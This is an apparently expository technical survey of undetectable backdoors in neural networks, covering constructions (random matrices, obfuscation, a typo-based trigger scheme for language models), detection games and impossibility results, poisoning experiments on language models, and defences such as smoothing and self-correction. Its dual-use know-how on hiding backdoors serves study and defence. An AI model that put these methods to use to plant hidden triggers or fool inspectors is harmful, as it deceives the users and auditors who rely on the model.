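- The first layer is a random matrix $A$ of normal numbers that turns $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$ of values, and training never changes it.
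- The remaining layers, taken together as a function $g$, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The ratio between the largest stretching factor and the smallest is the distortion $\beta$.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the 256 shades of grey in an image file.

The network computes $F(x) = g(Ax)$. The key is a vector $z$ of $n$ entries, each 1 or −1, for which $Az$ is almost zero. Then $A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$, so the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$, although the two differ in every coordinate.

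Such vectors also exist for honestly generated matrices. For each of the $2^n$ candidates for $z$, the entries of $Az$ are typically about $\sqrt n$ in size, and the chance that all $m$ entries are smaller than $\kappa\sqrt n$ is roughly $\kappa^m$. So about $2^n\kappa^m$ candidates pass, which is at least one when $\kappa$ is at least about $2^{-n/m}$.

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors from here on, vectors exist with $\kappa$ as small as $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. But the best known fast algorithm only reaches $\kappa = \sqrt{m/n} = 0.1$, and if the usual lattice problems are hard, no fast algorithm gets much below $1/\sqrt n = 0.01$. The company avoids the search by choosing $z$ first and then drawing a random matrix that suits it.

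The difficult part of the proof is to show that this reversal barely changes the distribution of $A$. Let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors that would serve as keys for $A$. The company's matrices follow the density

$$\rho_{\text{backdoored}}(A) \;\propto\; \rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\cdot N(A),$$

so a matrix with 10% more potential keys than average turns up 10% more often than it should. If $N(A)$ were the same for every matrix, the two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it varies little, with a variance of about $m/n$ relative to the square of its mean. The total variation distance, the largest advantage any test can have, is then about $\sqrt{m/n}$.

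### The guarantees at one size

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the distance is 0.1. If a coin toss decides whether an inspector receives an honest or a backdoored network, the inspector can guess correctly at most 55% of the time, even with unlimited computation.

An inspector can come within a constant factor of this limit by adding up the squares of all the entries of $A$. For a matrix without a backdoor, the total averages $mn$, or 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. In a backdoored matrix, each of the 100 rows has almost no component in the direction of $z$, which lowers the average by about 100. With one network, the inspector would be right only about 51.4% of the time. But if a company planted separate keys in everything it sold, an auditor who totalled the sums for about 1,800 networks would see a shift of three standard deviations. The lattice construction doesn't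 have this weakness, because the inspector's advantage is negligible and stays negligible over any polynomial number of networks.

The theorem also guarantees a strength of about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta} = \frac{2^{100}}{1{,}000\,\beta} \approx \frac{10^{27}}{\beta}.$$

The outputs for $x$ and $x+z$ are thus closer together, by this factor, than those of any two inputs a fast outsider could find.

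The distortion can offset much of that number. The theorem requires a variant of ReLU called leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. With a constant of 0.01, a common choice, each layer can contribute a factor of 100 to $\beta$. Even if the weight matrices after the first add no distortion, the guaranteed strength falls below one at the fourteenth layer. The actual strength might still be large, since the bound uses the worst case at every layer.

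### What the key can do

The key gives its holder pairs of inputs that the network treats alike. It does not let the holder choose an output, so a loan company could not use it to turn a refusal into an approval. The key would give no advantage with the bank's classifier anyway, because any two approved applications already produce the same output. The second constraint rules out such classifiers because their last layers map many values to a few.

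The natural setting is an image-search system in which a network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system matches images by comparing embeddings. A key holder could alter a picture heavily and still have it match the original, or plant a false match. Bogdanov and colleagues trained such a network on 60,000 small images of clothing, with a first layer that reduces 784 pixels to 256 values. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model. In their illustration, an ankle boot's embedding is much closer to the embedding of a visibly altered copy than to that of another boot.

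The theorem offers almost no protection when $n = 784$ and $m = 256$. At that size, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, and the guaranteed strength is below one even without distortion. The paper leaves the exact distance for such sizes to later work.

They also tested first layers alone, with $n = 100$ and $m$ between 10 and 30. The planted keys made $\|Az\|$ about $10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. A fourth algorithm, LLL, is the classic method for finding short lattice vectors and can recover a key if $\kappa$ is small enough. In trials with up to 50 inputs, it failed whenever $\kappa$ was above a certain threshold.

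These keys are far stronger than those the theorem covers. For $m = 30$, the theorem covers $\kappa$ only down to about $2^{-n/m} \approx 0.1$. When $\kappa$ is much smaller, the honest and backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that fast tests still can't distinguish them, but have not proved it.

### Two identical files

Suppose two companies deliver bit-for-bit identical networks of this kind. One company drew $A$ honestly. The other chose $z$ first and happened to get the same $A$, which is possible for any matrix that has at least one potential key. Anything that anyone could compute from one file, including a complete list of its colliding inputs, is the same for the other, and the companies differ only in that one knows a key.

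The construction therefore hides a fact about how the file was made, namely that its maker knows a key. Rice's theorem does not apply, because it concerns properties of the function a program computes, and this fact is not a property of that function or even of the weights. Even an inspector who could solve the halting problem would be no better off, since nearly every honestly trained network has potential keys too.

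In the lattice construction, by contrast, the hidden layer has more units than the input has coordinates, and a random first layer has almost no chance of containing a short vector $s$ whose inner product with every unit's weight vector is a half-integer. An exhaustive search for $s$ would therefore expose the backdoor, which stays hidden only because of the amount of computation the search requires.

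In the statistical case, an investigator can still get evidence from outside the file or from the backdoor's use. If someone submits two very different inputs whose outputs agree to 25 decimal places, that person almost certainly holds a key, because no one could find such a pair quickly without one. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using this to settle ownership. A trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can check the claim by running the network on $z$ and on a vector of zeros. An innocent trainer has no comparable way to prove from the finished model that they don't have a key.

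### Dual_EC_DRBG

Software has a well-known precedent for hiding a backdoor like this, so the ability to hide one is not good evidence that neural networks differ in kind from programs. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the precedent among earlier concerns about backdoors in cryptography. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for uses such as encryption keys. The standard contains two constants, $P$ and $Q$, which are points on an elliptic curve. One can add points on such a curve, and so multiply a point by a whole number.

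The generator keeps a secret internal state. In each round it derives a number $r$ from the state, outputs most of the digits of the point $rQ$, and uses $rP$ to make the next state. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out what would follow if somebody knew a number $e$ with $P = eQ$. That person could guess the 16 missing bits of $rQ$, which takes at most 65,536 attempts, and compute

$$e\,(rQ) = r\,(eQ) = rP.$$

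This reveals the next state, and with it all later output.

On the curves in the standard, such an $e$ exists for every choice of $P$ and $Q$ other than the zero point, but calculating it from the two points is infeasible. Somebody who picks $e$ first and derives $Q$ from it already knows $e$, and the resulting $Q$ has exactly the same distribution as an honest random choice. The total variation distance is zero, compared with 0.1 for the network above. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the same contrast between their matrices and older cryptographic functions, whose symmetry gives every instance the same number of solutions and so allows perfect hiding.

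Shumow and Ferguson showed that a backdoor was possible, but nobody could prove from the constants alone that anyone held $e$, and nobody has published it. Most people changed their minds because of documents from Edward Snowden, reported in newspapers in 2013, which indicated that the US National Security Agency had shaped the standard. NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

A program can hide a backdoor at least as well as a neural network, even when its source code and specification are public. In both cases, the backdoor needs a set of numbers that are supposed to be random and whose origin the user can't check. Few programs contain such numbers, and most of those that do are cryptographic. An unexplained 256-bit constant in a login program would be suspicious. A freshly initialised network consists almost entirely of supposedly random numbers, often millions of them, and each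 has an innocent explanation. Networks therefore differ from programs in degree, by offering many more places to hide this kind of backdoor.

### Pre-trained classifiers

Both white-box constructions require a first layer that training doesn't change, but many developers start from a network someone else has already trained. Two papers from 2026 study pre-trained image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues, gives a result that assumes sparse PCA is hard, and reports extensive experiments. Its guarantee is computational, so it applies only to fast detectors. Eggen and colleagues plant their backdoor in a modern classifier's latent space, the values it computes between input and output, and report that it survived several defences a client might apply after delivery. This is an experimental finding, so a better defence could still defeat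 the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues describe both papers as closer to practice than their own, but with weaker notions of undetectability.

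## Whether limits proved for arbitrary circuits hold for learned functions

An engineer can rewrite any circuit of logic gates as a neural network, so anything a cryptographer can hide in a circuit, they can also hide in some network. But training adjusts the weights a little at a time to fit examples, and it may never reach the weights that encode a cryptographic circuit. A proof about all circuits could therefore be correct but of little use to a bank assessing a classifier it has bought.

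### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The most general of these proofs use obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues considered an ideal version, in which anything one can compute from the obfuscated code one could also compute just by running the program. They proved that no method achieves this for every program, and proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An obfuscator of this kind turns a circuit into another circuit with the same outputs. For any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ of the same size that compute the same function,

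$$iO(C_0) \approx iO(C_1),$$

where $\approx$ again means that no fast test can tell the two apart.

With unlimited time, such an obfuscator could simply go through all circuits in a fixed order and return the first one that computes the same function as its input. The results for $C_0$ and $C_1$ would be identical. Doing something nearly as good in polynomial time is hard.

For almost twenty years nobody could construct indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) under assumptions that most cryptographers trusted. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction for all polynomial-size circuits that relies on four hardness assumptions. One is Learning With Errors, a relative of the lattice problem behind the random-features backdoor. Another concerns groups related to elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. The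 construction also needs the four problems to resist attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. So iO probably exists, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still calls it impractical.

### A backdoor in an obfuscated network

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues use iO to hide a backdoor in any network. The company trains a network normally and converts it into a circuit $C$. It adds a backdoor, obfuscates the result and converts it back into a network. The backdoored circuit splits its input into the main digits $w$ and two groups of low-order bits, $u$ and $\sigma$:

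$$\tilde C(w,u,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \hat C(w) & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(u) = t \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(vk, w, \sigma) \text{ accepts},\\ C(w) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$\hat C$ is the behavior the company wants, such as approving every loan. PRG is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches $\lambda$ random bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no fast test can distinguish from random ones. The company picks a secret $s$ and stores $t = \mathrm{PRG}(s)$.

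An honest circuit computes a different function from $\tilde C$, so iO alone does not make the two indistinguishable, and the proof needs an intermediate step. Suppose the company had stored a truly random string as $t$ instead. No fast test could detect the change. PRG has only $2^\lambda$ possible outputs among $2^{2\lambda}$ strings, so a random $t$ is almost certainly not one of them. For $\lambda = 128$, the chance that it is one is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. If it is not, the first check fails on every input, so the circuit computes exactly the same function as $C$. iO then applies, provided the company pads $C$ with idle gates to the same size.

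Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the company could not replace the generator with a logical formula that has a solution only in the backdoored network. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and for any particular solvable formula, a trivial test exists with the solution written into it.

The signature check prevents copying, so this backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues did not achieve. But the definition of honest training has to change so that an honest company obfuscates its network too. A bank that expected an ordinary trained network would notice the obfuscation.

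Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and training data, and compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code. But compiling is routine and takes little computation, while they describe their own constructions as purely theoretical. A bank that accepts an obfuscated network also loses most of the benefit of reading the weights, even if the company is honest. And because the backdoor is hidden in a circuit, the same proof covers an obfuscated login program with a bounded input and running time, so it gives no reason to think that networks hide backdoors better than software does.

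Their version for language models needs a further assumption, because a text prompt has no low-order digits. They assume a method of hiding bits in a prompt and reading them back out. As an illustration, they suggest typos, with the usual spelling of a word standing for 0 and a misspelling for 1, so a 128-bit secret would take 128 words. They do not build such a method and leave open how to prevent copying in language models.

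### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study a different task for the defender. Instead of judging the whole model, the defender judges one input at the moment somebody submits it. The bank would ask whether this application sets off a backdoor, and could refuse it if so. They define the task as a game over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
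2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs in $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and draw further inputs from $\mathcal D$, and must then accept or reject the input.

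The defender wins by accepting the random input or rejecting the trigger.

A real attacker would choose the trigger, but if the game allowed this, the defender could only guess. The attacker could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. The defender could also be left guessing if the attacker only saw the trigger before choosing $f$. If each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could let $f$ output 1 at $x^*$ and let $f^*$ output 1 at a random other input, which removes the special output at the trigger instead of adding one. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would then have a function with one special input and an unrelated input to judge.

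### Retraining as a defence

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number $d$ of inputs that functions in the class can label in all $2^d$ ways. Rules of the form "approve if income is at least $t$" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule approves the poorer of two customers and refuses the richer. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

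$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender is almost certain to win if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, and only then.

The attacker wins at larger $\varepsilon$ by using $d$ inputs that the class can label in every way. The attacker labels them at random and then flips one label. The result is also a random labelling, so it does not reveal which label changed.

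At smaller $\varepsilon$, the defender can work out what the original function would have output. For example, when $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and learns a new function from those examples alone. There is at least about an 82% chance that the examples include none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the output. The new function then depends only on the original function $f$, and the best learning method mispredicts a further random input at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. With enough votes, the defender provably wins about 98.5% of the time.

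The random trigger is essential here. A relearned function is right on most inputs, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input where the function is wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* adds that a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore apply only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion. A backdoor triggered by a signature check easily meets that condition. However, the learning method in the proof takes exponential time.

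### Defenders with limited time

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, approximate any function in it as closely as desired from random labelled examples. The defender can use that algorithm in place of the slow one, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

This argument requires the learner to recover only $f$, so it still works if $f$ comes from a learnable class and $f^*$ is an arbitrary obfuscated circuit, as long as the two rarely differ and the trigger is random. If the bank could retrain a good copy of the honest classifier from its answers, the attacker would lose this game even with an obfuscated backdoor.

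Efficient defence does not require efficient learning. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of $2^n$ functions, each with its own random table of outputs. No fast algorithm can learn such a function from examples. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted $f^*$ and the defender wins by default. They acknowledge that this example is contrived, and offer decision trees as a more natural one.

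A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth $k$ receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the trigger reaches depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If the attacker may change the output on at most a fraction $2^{-40}$ of inputs, $a + b$ must be at least 40, so one of the depths is at least 20. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject any input that reaches depth 20, with an error rate below 0.1%. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that learns all such trees from random examples.

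This defence examines how the function computes its output, an approach that is harder to apply to logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that differs on a single input from a simple one without a backdoor, yet on random inputs each possible combination of values reaches each gate at least an eighth of the time. A defender looking for gates in an unusual state would find none, although rewriting the formula exposes the trigger.

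Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for arbitrary circuits if iO and one-way functions exist. In their proof, the original $f$ is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. A secret key $K$ determines one bit for each input, and without the key the bits look random. Cryptographers can "puncture" $K$ at $x^*$, producing a key that gives the correct bit everywhere else but no usable information about the bit at $x^*$. The attacker obfuscates a circuit that contains the punctured key and the wrong bit for $x^*$.

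The argument compares both circuits with a third, which has the punctured key and the correct bit. The third circuit computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in one stored bit, and a fast defender who has only the punctured key can't tell which value is correct. Such a defender therefore does no better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would win, because the original and backdoored functions do differ, though on only one input in $2^n$. A defender who had $K$ would also win.

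Unlike the bank's classifier, the original function in this proof could not be learned from examples. The theorem rules out a fast defence that works for every circuit, but it does not give an attacker a way to defeat every fast defence for a typical trained classifier. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how trained networks compute their answers.

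### Detectors that know nothing about the attacker

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion without using cryptography. In its setting, an attacker replaces some training examples with examples from another distribution, someone then trains a network in the usual way, and a detector has to tell whether the replacement happened. The theorem covers detectors that have unlimited computing time, see the whole training set and know the clean distribution exactly, but know only that the attacker's distribution overlaps little with the clean one.

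If there are infinitely many possible examples, every such detector does no better than a coin toss against some attacker. If there are $|\mathcal X|$ of them, a detector with error probability $\alpha$ needs roughly

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples, where $\beta$ limits the overlap between the two distributions. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, that is at least $10^{942}$. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is only about 60.

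The square root comes from how soon examples start to repeat. Suppose clean examples are uniformly random, and the attacker draws from a secret set containing one in a thousand of the possible examples. A poisoned training set looks just like a clean one until some example appears twice. Repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

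But clean images in this example are random static. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny fraction of the $10^{1888}$ possible images, and a practical detector can use that fact. The theorem applies to detectors that must work for every clean distribution, and as in Cohen's theorem about viruses, the problem case is different for each detector. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can succeed in specific settings, and conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attacker.

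Christiano and colleagues make such assumptions, which is why their defender can win. Their class of functions has limited flexibility, and their trigger comes from the clean distribution. The attacker in Pichler and colleagues' theorem can draw triggers from a region that clean examples hardly ever reach, so learning from clean examples gives no information about those triggers. Christiano's defender also judges single inputs, but that does not explain the difference, because Pichler and colleagues extend their theorem to that task.

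### What an attacker can install through training data

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only influence labels in the training data has much less power than one who can edit weights. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and the attacker can influence training only through examples labelled by that rule. If the finished network responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, it has learned the rule from examples. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that no fast algorithm can learn. If a rule can be planted this way, a defender can also learn it by rerunning the training with the same number of labelled examples.

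Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers to train on, the attacker's models classified new lists under the easy rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed near 50%. The attacker's models reached 82 to 87% accuracy on their training lists under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the examples but had not learned the rule.

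Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that this kind of training fails on the hard rule. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. Poisoning can easily install a fixed secret phrase as a trigger, and a bank that has never seen the phrase has no examples to learn from. Kaneko partly addressed this by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. The search supplied good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten. The search also started from the attacker's chosen response, which a real inspector might not know.

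A company that delivers a finished network can do more than poison the training data. It can also edit the weights, as in the signature construction, or choose the random numbers used in training, as in the random-features construction. Kaneko's theorem does not cover either method.

### Large trained transformers

The theorems differ in what they assume:

| Result | Trigger | Defender | Functions |
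|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues: undetectable | Chosen by the attacker | Fast, reads all weights | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too |
| Christiano and colleagues: defence possible | Random | Unlimited time, judges one input | Classes with VC dimension well below $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Christiano and colleagues: defence impossible | Random | Fast, judges one input | All polynomial-size circuits |
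| Pichler and colleagues: detection impossible | From any distribution far from the clean one | Unlimited time, knows nothing of the attacker | No restriction |
| Kaneko: trigger rule can be learned | Follows a rule taught through labels | Fast, has labelled triggers | Whatever the attacker's training can learn |

A large trained transformer belongs to the class of polynomial-size circuits, for which fast defence is impossible in general. It also belongs to the much smaller class of functions that training produces. Nobody has described that smaller class mathematically, so nobody can prove that the class is efficiently learnable or defendable.

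A known limit on transformers brings the results about circuits slightly closer to learned functions. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input length can simulate one step of a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of that depth can be defended efficiently. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, such circuits cannot be learned efficiently, so an efficient defence for the whole class could not rely on relearning the function.

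Relearning a large language model would also be expensive. The proof uses $200\ln(1/\delta)$ votes for an error probability of $\delta$, which means more than 900 retrained copies for 99% confidence, although fewer might be enough in practice. The copies would also word their answers differently from the original. ARC suggests treating a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring unimportant differences such as phrasing, but the defender would still have to decide which differences are unimportant.

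## The case that networks are easier to clean: removal without detection

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. The bank could assume that every network it buys has a backdoor, and apply a procedure that destroys backdoors but leaves the classifier useful.

Removing a backdoor without first finding it seems easier in a network than in a program. Changing a weight from 0.5130 to 0.5131 usually moves a loan applicant's score only slightly, while changing one bit of a binary may send a jump to the wrong instruction and crash the program. A bank can also average a network's scores over several similar applications, or train the network further on the bank's own records, and then check whether accuracy has suffered. A login program has no scores to average, and training can't adjust its instructions.

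### Averaging over noise

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a procedure called smoothing. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and averages the scores. The smoothed network is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\,[h(x+t)],$$

where every coordinate of $t$ is a normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose a network outputs +1 to approve a loan and −1 to refuse it, and refuses a certain customer at every amount near 20,000 except the trigger, 20,017. The bank makes many copies of the requested amount, adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each, rounds them to whole numbers, and averages the network's outputs. If the customer asks for 20,017, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies still equal 20,017, so the average is −0.992. A request for 20,000 gets the same average to three decimal places, so the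 trigger no longer works.

Suppose instead that the network approves every amount from 27,000 to 28,000. A request for 27,500 leaves this band only if the noise exceeds 500, which happens less than once in a million times, so the average is almost exactly +1 and the trigger still works. The customer had to change the request by 7,500, or 75 times the standard deviation of the noise.

The general bound, for scores between −1 and 1, is

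$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt 2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The published proof omits a cross term, but the bound is correct. The standard formula for the overlap of two normal distributions improves the constant from 3.84 to about 0.8.

Changing the lowest bit of all 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{784} = 28$. With the better constant and noise of 25 grey levels per pixel, the smoothed score changes by at most $0.8 \times 28/25 \approx 0.9$, which can't turn a score of −1 into an approval. But changing every pixel by eight levels, which may still be hard to see, moves the image by 224. The bound is then about 7, which guarantees nothing because two scores never differ by more than 2.

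This protection requires no assumptions about the network, but the accuracy guarantee assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the right answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Smoothing then increases the average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates, which is $1{,}400L$ in the image example. If the right answer can go from −1 to 1 within a distance of 1,400, the bound on the extra error is 2, which again guarantees nothing. The bank can still measure the actual loss of accuracy on its own test data, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Cohen and others in which several real networks remained accurate after smoothing.

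Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed for each decision. According to the theorem's estimate, about 1,060 runs of the network are enough to find the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network or the input.

A company that knows $\sigma$ can choose a larger trigger. Without error correction, the signature backdoor is fragile. If noise flips each bit of a 512-bit signature with probability 1%, the whole signature survives only 0.6% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message can survive some errors, would let the backdoor withstand noise much smaller than the trigger.

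A company could also favour one person by making the network approve every application close to that person's. Such applications are so rare that the network's overall accuracy barely changes, but all the noisy copies of that person's application fall among them. To defeat this attack, the bank has to query the network far from the application it wants to judge.

### Self-correcting programs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way to do this in research on ordinary programs from the 1980s and 1990. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, pick a random number $u$ and compute

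$$(x+u) + (y-u),$$

using $P$ for all three operations. With $n = 100$, $x = 37$, $y = 45$ and $u = 80$, the two inner results are 17 and 65, and their sum is 82. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time, so the most common answer over many choices of $u$ is almost certainly right. This procedure is called self-correction. It never tries to find out where $P$ is wrong.

The example assumes random errors. An attacker who corrupted every sum beginning with 37 would defeat it, since the first call always has 37 as an input. For a linear function of one number, such as $f(x) = ax \bmod n$, self-correction also works against an attacker, because

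$$f(x) = f(x+u) - f(u)$$

and both $x+u$ and $u$ are uniformly random. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of the inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time, even if $x$ is one of the corrupted inputs. The final subtraction has to run on code that the user trusts.

### The guarantee of oblivious defence

In the 2024 paper, a backdoor is any malicious choice among the many functions that are accurate on average. The defence has to make that choice irrelevant. For each population of labelled examples $\mathcal D$, the defender fixes a distribution of clean models $\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}$ that does not depend on the suspect model $f$. A procedure $M$ is secure if

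$$\mathrm{TV}\big(M(f),\, \mathcal G_{\mathcal D}\big) \le \mathrm{negl}(s) \quad \text{for every } f \text{ with error at most } \varepsilon_0,$$

where TV is the total variation distance and $s$ is a security parameter that the defender sets. An honest model and a backdoored one therefore lead to almost the same distribution of results. The bank can check with a modest number of examples whether $f$ is accurate enough. It has to assume that $\mathcal D$ belongs to a suitable family, but it doesn't have to trust the company.

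The attacker may aim at any input, whereas in the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the attacker chose the distribution and the trigger was picked at random. The clean model may still be wrong on a particular application, because the guarantee is only that the company did not choose the error.

The strongest result concerns functions of $n$ inputs that are each 1 or −1. A parity is the product of some subset of the inputs, and every function is a weighted sum of parities:

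$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

A function is "$\tau$-heavy" if every weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. The defender queries the suspect model using Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin's 1989 method to list the parities with large weights. The defender then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labelled examples.

The company can't influence the list if its model is accurate enough. If $\tau = 0.3$, for example, the theorem requires a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2 = 0.0025$, both for the suspect model and for the best $\tau$-heavy function, so the two functions' weights differ by at most 0.1. Every parity that belongs on the list then has a weight of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and every other parity has at most 0.1, so the method finds the same list whatever the company did.

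This class includes shallow decision trees, for which cleaning can be much faster than learning. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of $n$, the known method of learning from random examples takes time that grows like $n^{\log n}$, or about $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 1,000. Cleaning takes polynomial time. But for a tree of depth 10 with yes-or-no answers, the theorem allows the suspect model to be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. It also requires the inputs to be uniformly random, unlike loan applications.

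### Linear and polynomial functions

If the right answer is close to a linear function of $n$ real numbers, the defender can correct one answer at a time without any labelled examples. The identity used for modular arithmetic fails here because $x - u$ may lie outside the permitted region or in a part of it that the company has corrupted. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a line through $x$ so that each point on its own is uniformly random. They extrapolate linearly from the answers at those points to estimate the answer at $x$, repeat this with other lines, and take the median of the estimates.

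The extension magnifies errors. In a ball with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume lies near the surface, so for an $x$ at the centre the two points might be 0.98 and 0.99 of a radius away. An error of 0.001 in each answer can then become an error of about 0.2 at $x$. The theorem therefore requires most of the model's answers to be $20n$ times as accurate as the corrected ones. The company can still steer the result within the remaining margin. A second version removes any systematic bias if the noise in the true labels is not malicious and the defender has some labelled examples.

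For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender needs $d+1$ points on each line, and errors grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. Any defender who must recover the true function faces some growth of this kind. In a high-dimensional ball, the polynomial $(1-\|x\|^2)^{d/2}$ is close to zero on nearly all of the ball but equals 1 at the centre, so a model that always outputs zero looks accurate but can't be used to recover the value at the centre.

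No such method can work for all data. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that if inputs may follow any distribution, learning a function by querying it is essentially no easier than learning it from random examples. A general method of cleaning through queries would therefore be as hard as training a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and leave open whether real data often have enough structure for such a method to work and whether reading the weights would help.

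### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

The bank might instead train the delivered network further. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. If a tiny change has no effect, the weight stays the same.

The persistence theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues says that any network can be rewritten so that it computes the same function and gradient descent never changes it. The proof puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a node that takes a majority vote:

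$$v_1 + v_2 + v_3 \ge \tfrac32.$$

Changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The final node is also stable because the copies always agree, so any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result. Every derivative is therefore zero, whatever examples and measure of error the bank uses. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, which modern networks generally avoid because gradient descent can't train them. A bank that tried to train such a network would notice that training changed nothing. The majority vote does not protect the backdoor against random noise added to all the weights at once, or against training a fresh network on the old one's outputs.

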